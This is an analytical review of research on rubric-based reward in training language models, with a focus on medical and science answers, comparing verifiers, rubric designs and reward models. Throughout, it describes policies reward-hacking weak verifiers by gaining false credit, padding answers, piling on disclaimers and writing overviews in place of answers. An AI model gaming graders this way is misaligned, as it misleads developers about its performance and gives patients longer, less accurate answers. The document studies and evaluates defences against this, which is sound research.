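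Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech ratings used a Rasch model with an extra term for each step of the answer scale. Across 33 language models, more capable models tended to be more severe, meaning less willing to mark a comment as hateful (correlation 0.52). The direction may differ for medical criteria, but a developer who replaces a grader with a newer model should expect total scores to shift even if the answers stay the same.

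Adjusting for severity would matter less for HealthBench's physicians, since severity explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Most of their disagreements concern particular answers, and a Rasch model treats such disagreements as poor fit. Poor fit can still help identify problems with a criterion. If good answers fail it as often as bad ones do, its wording may be ambiguous or it may measure something else. The two haemophilia criteria about calling for help would probably stand out too, because the model assumes that verdicts on different criteria are independent after accounting for quality, difficulty and severity. A good fit doesn't show that the criteria have anything to do with care, since a checklist about headings and bullet points could also fit perfectly.

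## Training models to satisfy medical and science rubrics

HealthBench scores answers that a model has already written. Developers also use rubrics as training rewards, and a model can then learn to meet the criteria in ways their writers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, examines two ways this training can fail. The verifier may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

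### The policy, the verifiers and the panel

The main model trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. Two runs trained it on 12,519 medical prompts and two others on 19,806 science prompts. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a verifier marked every criterion in that prompt's rubric as met or not met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for its group of 16.

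The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reproduce one of its medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout*, for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Some check facts, such as that the injury is most common between the ages of one and four. Others require surface features: the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and two names for the condition used at least twice each. Another requires a direct statement of the age range without unnecessary verbosity, which is hard to reconcile with the rest.

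In each domain, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each verifier's verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained policy's answers, and with those of medical and science experts on answers from older GPT-4 models.

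| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Agreement with experts (macro F1), medicine | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Agreement with experts (macro F1), science | 74.5 | 80.1 |

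The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against the experts, about the same as the strong verifier. The weak verifier scored only four to six points lower. All these figures are for answers from models that had not been trained against a verifier. Training made the difference between the two verifiers much larger.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Every 25 training steps, the researchers gave the policy 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the verifier had not credited at the previous check but now did. They then calculated an exploitation rate:

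$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The count leaves out credits that only one or two panel members reject, so it is a cautious estimate.

With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did no better in medicine with the weak verifier. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

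The rate can rise without the policy exploiting the verifier more, because mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits once the policy runs out of real improvements. The rewards are clearer evidence. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the reward from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the verifier's reward kept rising. The policy improved at first, but its later gains appeared only in the verifier's scores. Its HealthBench score also rose and then fell, from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450. The paper reports this late loss as 25% of the earlier gain, though its own scores give 19%.

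### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs in which the verifier gave credit by mistake. They had GPT-5.4 explain each mistake in one sentence, then grouped the explanations. Three kinds of error were about equally common. The published descriptions leave out the medical content, so the answers in these examples are invented.

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** A criterion requires the name of an antibiotic and the length of the course. The answer names the antibiotic only, and the verifier marks the criterion as met.
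- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** A criterion requires the answer to tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen before surgery. The answer suggests reviewing all medicines with the surgeon, and the verifier infers the rest.
- **Matching the topic instead of the claim (29.4%).** A criterion requires the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The answer mentions that pregnancy affects the blood, and the verifier accepts that.

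The first error violated the grading prompt, which told the verifier to give credit only when an answer met every part of a criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of error types hardly varied across verifiers, across domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric verification rather than blind spots in one model. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions were based on the assumption that the verifier had been wrong. The analysis therefore couldn't identify cases where the panel was too strict.

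All three errors make a criterion about substance behave like one about a surface feature. If a verifier gives credit for mentioning a topic without making the right claim about it, a policy that learns to mention many topics will earn that credit. Splitting compound criteria into single items should help with the first error but not with the other two.

### A warning sign that needs no judge

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable those same answers were when the rubric was absent. With $x$ for the prompt, $C$ for the rubric and $o$ for an answer, the self-internalisation gap is the average, per token, of

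$$\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)$$

A gap of −0.2 means that each token is typically about 18% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in its prompt.

Within each run, the gap correlated between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reward from the panel's verdicts, and it peaked within 100 steps of that reward. The training verifier's reward kept rising until the end or almost the end of every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. The gap takes little compute to measure and can therefore be used to choose a stopping point when the verifier is weak. It can't be used to detect a fault in the rubric, because the gap also narrows when a policy follows a bad rubric more closely.

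In the same test, rubric scores depended heavily on whether the model knew the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its instructions included the criteria, compared with 0.25 without them. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the criteria above about 0.38. Some of the difference comes from copying, since many criteria state the fact they require. But the model may also have known many of the facts without knowing that a rubric's author would list them.

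### Better rubric scores and worse answers

The strong verifier largely fixed the mistaken credits, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

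The judges without the rubric also rated every answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. Using a stronger verifier reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

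A developer relying on HealthBench would have missed all of this. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.319 by step 350 and then levelled off. Yet when judges without a rubric compared the two models' answers to HealthBench questions, they rated the trained model slightly lower overall (4.41, against 4.64), with lower marks for factual correctness and conciseness. HealthBench is a weak check on RubricHub because both mostly reward answers for including particular content, even though HealthBench's criteria came from physicians and RubricHub's from language models.

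### Why added content paid

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics of 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, had 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, had 8.6%. The researchers included checks of factual accuracy in the absence-based group. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

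| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
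| Makes no false claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Overall, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer, increased the most.

The rubric's weights did little to discourage bad content. The 14.9-point gain on presence-based criteria, which carried 90.2% of the weight, added about 13.4 points to the total score. If the trained policy had failed every absence-based criterion, meaning every rule about errors and unwanted content, it would have lost about 4.4 points (51.6 × 0.086) and kept about two-thirds of those 13.4 points.

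This imbalance is understandable, because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or ramble. About half of all the weight went to specific facts, so the presence-based criteria checked more than formatting. Stating a correct fact about pregnancy usually improves an answer about pregnancy. But a model is rewarded for adding that fact and barely penalized for surrounding it with three doubtful sentences.

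### Doubts about the evidence

The judges who worked without the rubric still had a prompt that defined the five qualities in the table and instructed them to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Conciseness and relevance both penalise padding. The result therefore shows that training on a detailed rubric lowered the score on a short general one that disfavoured length by design. No patients or physicians compared the answers. In the PRISM ratings, people tended to reward length, though the answers they rated were far shorter than these.

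The factual correctness rating probably fell because answers made more claims. The prompt tied the rating to the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and three or four earning a 3. If 5% of a model's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and gets a 3, although the model is no less reliable per claim. Across training, answers that met more presence-based criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44 within prompts) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed no relation to those criteria (−0.01). The lower rating isn't unfair, since a patient who reads three false statements is worse off than one who reads a single false statement, but it doesn't mean that the policy lost medical knowledge.

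Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is correlational. They did not train a policy on a rubric with more weight on errors to see whether the problem disappeared. They also ran each setting only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary between random seeds. The main policy was small, and they did not report judgements made without the rubric for the two larger policies.

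Later work supports the finding in medicine but shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times on a similar medical rubric reward, then asked two models to compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and GPT-5.6-luna did in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90.3% for GPT-5.6-luna, so a study with only one judge could have reached either conclusion. Both judges had to weigh usefulness, relevance and unnecessary length, and they evidently weighed them very differently.

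### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried to stop policies from relying on particular criteria. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a different random part of the rubric at each training step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria, and scores all answers to a prompt on the criteria that remain. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary, for example, gets no reward for it when the criterion about organisation is missing.

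Researchers trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score answers to new questions using other rubrics. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the full rubric, Sonnet's score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak, and by the end every answer ran to the length limit. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

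Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA. Peak scores rose much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% on HealthBench and from 67.5% to 69.8% on ResearchQA, so most of the benefit comes from a slower decline after the peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a higher score than the late average with half the criteria dropped, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or a signal like the self-internalisation gap.

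One of the largest gains also disappeared in a second run. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with 50% dropout first scored 26.2% on HealthBench, three points above the model trained without dropout. In the second run it scored 23.1%, no better than the model without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

Many rubrics contain several versions of the same requirement, which weakens random dropout. If three criteria require the same fact and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. Yang and colleagues' second method, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the requirement is left out 50% of the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in their comparisons.

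Dropout doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average. Yang and colleagues show that, before rewards are rescaled within each group, dropout adds noise to each answer's advantage over the others but keeps the expected advantages in the same proportions. The noise is greatest for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Dropout may discourage narrow tricks, but it can't supply a penalty that the rubric lacks. The tests don't show whether dropout helps when a penalty is missing, because the stronger judge also scored answers against rubrics.

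### Grouping criteria that belong together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the sum more than the list of criteria. When a score adds up separate criteria, an answer that misses the one urgent decision can make up the points with easy advice. Its method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups that match the stages of good care. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. With $W_k$ for the total weight of group $k$, and $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

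$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a rubric about a feverish baby has six equally weighted criteria, three on when to seek urgent care and three on comfort at home. An answer that meets all three comfort criteria and two of the urgent-care criteria scores 5/6 if the criteria are summed. It scores only 3/6 if they are grouped, because missing one urgent-care criterion forfeits that group's credit. Each group also loses its credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

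Before training, the researchers tested the incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the rewards changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Separate criteria, summed | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Mahmoud and colleagues' correlations lack this kind of deliberate change. Under the ordinary sum, naming an item raised the score eight times as much as deleting the most important advice lowered it. Even ProRubric's penalty for the deletion was small.

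After training, the researchers measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench questions. Coverage is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 consensus criteria, which include whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
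| Separate criteria, summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training cut appropriateness by more than half on average over three runs, which is better evidence than a single run. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral must not be buried in text. Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which shows that how scores are added up matters in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics lack penalties, could account for much of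 the other two-thirds.

In medicine, ProRubric's elaborate groups did no better than having the verifier read the whole checklist and give one overall score. They helped more in science, recovering 7.5 points of appropriateness, while neither the overall score nor simple grouping recovered more than 3.2. No version of rubric training got back to the untrained model's 54.1, but a model trained to imitate answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, reached 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Rubrics may be safer for selecting answers than for training on the score, as one would expect if many of their criteria are only correlated with quality. But the study doesn't separate the effect of selection from the skill of the model that wrote the answers, and the imitating model lost 5 points on a hard science exam.

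DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and judged the results. Using another model to write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points, which largely removes the concern about using one model for both tasks. But the judge's agreement with physicians was weakest on complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 between physicians), and the dispute was about whether very long answers are appropriate.

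### Balancing the parts of a rubric

The total rubric score can also rise while scores on some criteria fall. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) used a language model to sort the criteria of chat rubrics into five areas: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. As training raised the total score, the score for communication style stagnated, and the score on criteria about conciseness fell steadily. Those areas had little weight, so the policy could do worse on them with little effect on the total.

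To fix this, they standardise the scores in each area before combining them. For each prompt, they subtract the group's average score in an area from each answer's score and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the standardised scores across areas with equal weight, so an area with two criteria counts as much as one with twenty. Averaging the raw area scores gave worse results than the ordinary sum (64.8 against 67.4 on a chat benchmark), which the researchers attribute to areas with widely spread scores dominating the average.

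Xia and colleagues also tested Rubric Dropout on the same model, Qwen3-4B, which allows a direct comparison. The scores are averages over the last third of training.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sum | Dropout, 30% | Dropout, 50% | Balanced areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 68.7 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science exam) | 40.7 | 43.9 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
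| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Balancing did best on chat and science but was level with dropout in medicine, where the rubrics' weight was already spread more evenly. The science exam is scored against correct answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the nine-point gain on it. But the exam has only 198 questions, and Xia and colleagues report no repeated runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the gap between two methods on the same exam ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three seeds.

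Each prompt's rubric covered only two to five areas, and balancing can't restore the areas a rubric leaves out. For chat, Xia and colleagues used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to cover missing areas. They used a regression to remove the part of its score that the rubric's areas already explained, and treated the remainder as one more area. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 79.6, compared with 78.1 for adding the rubric and model rewards and 77.1 for the reward model alone.

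The remainder contains whatever the rubric misses, including the reward model's own faults. Fein and colleagues found that this model penalises hedging, and another audit found that it rewarded triple spaces and an invented quotation. A regression against the rubric's areas cannot separate a preference for clear explanation from a preference for triple spaces.

### Repairing rubrics before training

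The other remedies leave the text of most criteria alone or reorganise it. The RubricArmor method, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), searches a rubric for loopholes before any policy trains on it. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

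In one example, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that does so but places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the continent. The method works here, but the task has no natural end, because each new criterion catches one error and an answer could just as well get the river or the population wrong.

The repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score in 77.1% of pairs across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on looking for exploits. Accuracy was 72.8% when the system revised rubrics in response to sample answers but did not try to cheat. The researchers also report that training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. In the main tests, the same language model attacked,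 repaired and reviewed the rubrics, so any exploit it couldn't find or recognise would remain in them.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

All these studies rely on another model to decide which credits are false. CHERRL, a test environment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues write in *Rubric Dropout* that CHERRL plants known biases in the judge and detects when the policy starts to exploit them. If the planted bias favoured answers that open with a compliment, for instance, the experimenters could count compliments during training without relying on another model.

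CHERRL only diagnoses reward hacking, but it would be a good place to compare remedies. ProRubric and RubricArmor mainly change what earns credit, so they might not protect against a bias planted in the judge. Dropout might do little against a judge that favours compliments on every criterion, since the judge would score the remaining criteria with the same bias. Success against a planted bias would still be limited evidence about ordinary training, where nobody knows in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

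## Rubrics and reward models compared on the same tasks

Most remedies for the failures of rubric training keep the rubric and change its wording or how it combines its criteria. A developer could also drop the rubric and train on a reward model's score. To choose between them, the developer needs to know which scorer better predicts people's preferences between existing answers, and which produces the better model after training. The better predictor may not produce the better model, because training may lead the model to write high-scoring answers unlike any the scorer was tested on.

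### Predicting preferences

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often different scorers pick the preferred answer from a pair. One scorer was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment. The others used GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model from OpenAI, as a judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, or with criteria the researchers derived from 36,591 recorded preferences.

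The first column below is the average of 12 scores from the benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The next two columns come from parts of RewardBench 2.

| Scorer | Average | Safety | Precise instruction following | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 90.3 | 96.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 87.0 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 55.2 |
| Judge with self-written rubrics | 78.5 | 84.4 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
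| Judge with learned criteria | 87.2 | 72.4 | 81.9 | 82.8 |

The reward model had the highest average, but nearly all of its lead over the learned criteria came from safety. Without the two safety scores, the reward model averages 89.2 and the learned criteria average 89.1. Sun and colleagues point out that Skywork's developers trained the reward model on a dedicated safety dataset, whereas only 33 of the 1,024 learned criteria concern safety.

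The learned criteria raised the judge's average by only 0.2 points, so the judge was almost as accurate on these benchmarks without them. Self-written rubrics lowered the average by 8.5 points. The judge also has about 15 times as many parameters as the reward model, and the two learned from different data. The comparison therefore shows how well the two finished systems work but can't isolate the effect of using criteria.

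The ranking changed on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen so that surface cues often mislead judges. The learned criteria scored close to the 83.1% achieved by rubrics that people wrote for each question. The reward model scored 61.0%, but this is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary answers, because any scorer that relies on surface cues will do badly on pairs selected this way. The learned criteria also worked with four other judges, and averaged 80.6% across all five.

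Some details of the RubricBench result are puzzling. With only one criterion per prompt, the judge scored 81.5%, compared with 55.2% for the same judge without any criteria. Only 32 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues counted were of criteria about code, yet accuracy on code pairs was 83.4%, so more general criteria must have decided most of those pairs. The total number of selections is also hard to explain, since six criteria for each of 1,147 pairs would make only 6,882. An independent replication would make the result more convincing.

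### Rubrics that mislead the judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested why self-written rubrics often fail to help. They trained Qwen3-8B to reason about two answers and pick the better one. The original model then wrote five rubrics for each question in RM-Bench's hard set, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the comparison used 300 questions that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

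| Rubric given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Good | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Bad | 49.3% | 39.6% |

GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from how the researchers sorted them. But the judges clearly followed the rubrics, because bad ones made them reject answers they would otherwise have correctly chosen.

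The C2 method trains one model to write helpful rubrics and a judge to identify misleading ones. The judge decides without any rubric it classifies as misleading. With Qwen3-8B, C2 averaged 78.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics and 75.6% when self-written rubrics were added.

In C2, the model that writes the rubric reads both answers first. This makes it easier to find a relevant difference between them but, unlike HealthBench's rubrics, the resulting rubric isn't fixed in advance. The rubric could also justify a preference for the more attractive answer.

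### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

A scorer can do well on a test set by detecting surface features that happen to correlate with the right answers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for such features in RewardBench 2. A language model proposed patterns that a program could check, such as "more than 300 words". The researchers tested whether each pattern predicted which answers were preferred, then repeated the test on data they had set aside.

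The table compares their results with the accuracy Sun and colleagues reported on five of the benchmark's six parts. An odds ratio of 1 means the pattern makes no difference.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Patterns found | Example | Odds ratio | Reward model | Learned criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words in preferred answers | 25.5 | 96.7 | 72.4 |
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words in rejected answers | 6.4 | 98.4 | 87.5 |
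| Factuality | 3 | Section headings in preferred answers | 2.8 | 84.5 | 80.6 |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" in preferred answers | 22.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None of 95 candidates | – | 64.1 | 81.9 |

Some of these patterns are strong. In the safety part, 89% of answers with apologetic words were preferred ones, and the odds ratio implies about 24% for answers without them. In the Focus part, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were rejected ones, compared with an implied 42% of shorter answers.

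The reward model had its largest leads in the two parts with the most patterns, and its largest deficit in the part with none. Surface features may therefore have contributed to its high scores, but neither study tested this, and five parts are too few to rule out coincidence. The reward model's safety training could also explain these results. In addition, a refusal is often the right answer to a dangerous request, so an apology may accompany a preferred answer because refusing was correct.

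The learned criteria's advantage in precise instruction following probably comes from the criteria and not just from the larger judge, because the same judge scored only 67.5 without them. But the absence of patterns doesn't prove that this part contains no shortcuts, because, as Ravuru and Srivastava note, their method can't distinguish a lack of surface signals from signals their patterns couldn't express.

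Researchers could run a more direct test by removing the apology from a refusal without changing the refusal itself, or by comparing answers of equal length in the Focus part. A sharp drop in the reward model's accuracy would be good evidence that it had relied on apologies or length.

### Training on checklists or reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of training signals in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two answers to each. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for every prompt and scored both answers on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 attempts at each score. A program also checked exact requirements, such as the number of commas.

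The weighted average of the item scores determined which answer counted as better, and the researchers then trained the smaller model on these choices with DPO. For comparison, they trained other copies on choices from two reward models, or from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
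| Judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 76.4 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

IFEval tests exact format requirements, and InFoBench tests more open-ended ones. The paper gives an average of 76.0 for Skywork on IFEval, but the four scores average 76.4.

The checklist beat the better reward model by 2.2 points on IFEval and 0.6 on InFoBench. It beat the judge's single overall score by 3.4 and 8.0 points. The second comparison is fairer because both methods use the same judge, although the programs that checked exact requirements may explain part of the gain.

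Both tests measure whether an answer meets a list of requirements, which is very close to what the checklist rewards. But on AlpacaEval, which compares whole answers, training on the Skywork model's choices beat training on checklists "by a large margin", even though the same training lowered scores on IFEval and on FollowBench, another test of specific requirements. The strongest argument for the checklist is that it was the only source of choices that improved scores on all five of the study's benchmarks.

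Xia and colleagues' chat results also favour reward models for general conversation, since training on a Skywork reward model alone beat training on a rubric with balanced areas. Someone who wants a model to obey detailed instructions has good reason to use checklists, but the title's claim that checklists are better is too broad.

In early experiments with the checklists, models sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist requiring a direct response without excessive or off-topic information, and gave it the maximum weight.

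C2 compares more closely matched training signals. Kawabata and Sugawara trained policies with DPO on choices made by either the C2 judge or the judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. Both judges started from the same base model.

| Training of the policy | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Tulu3-8B, AlpacaEval | Tulu3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 70.1 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
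| Judge without rubrics | 38.2 | 71.8 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| C2 | 40.9 | 74.6 | 25.0 | 26.8 |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. This is the best evidence here that rubrics can improve training when the preferences stay the same. But C2 needs more computation, because it generates 16 candidate rubrics for each training example and runs a rubric writer alongside the judge. The model it was compared with writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer, so the result doesn't show that C2 would beat a reward model that assigns a single number.

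### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the success of training depends mainly on how accurately the scorer ranks the best answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so misranking them does more harm than misranking answers the policy will rarely write.

Their proof gives each answer a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over the answers that the original policy writes. The scorer assigns scores with the same even spread, but may put the answers in the wrong order. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of an answer with score $u$, the ideal trained policy has average quality

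$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

As before, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a score of 1 gets about 148 times as much weight as one with a score of 0.5.

If the scorer ranks every answer correctly, the formula gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the bottom half hardly changes this, but reversing the top half lowers it to 0.60. In this model, average quality is also the chance of beating a random answer from the original policy. All three cases are equally far from that policy, so the penalty for moving away from it would be the same for each.

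The proof assumes that a score depends only on an answer's true quality, so equally good answers must get the same score. Rewarding padding breaks that assumption. When surface features affect the score, the most heavily weighted answers may be bad answers that have the rewarded features. The scorer then has to be accurate on high-scoring answers as well as good ones, and a test that contains only good answers could miss the worst errors.

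Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by comparing strong answers, aiming to score the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt, then compared two answers and added or revised criteria to capture their differences. In the iterative version, it compared the two answers from a pool that scored highest on the current rubric. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

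The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Training | General prompts, win rate | Health, win rate | HealthBench score | Finance, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a strong model's answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| Initial rubrics | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
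| Rubrics refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% |
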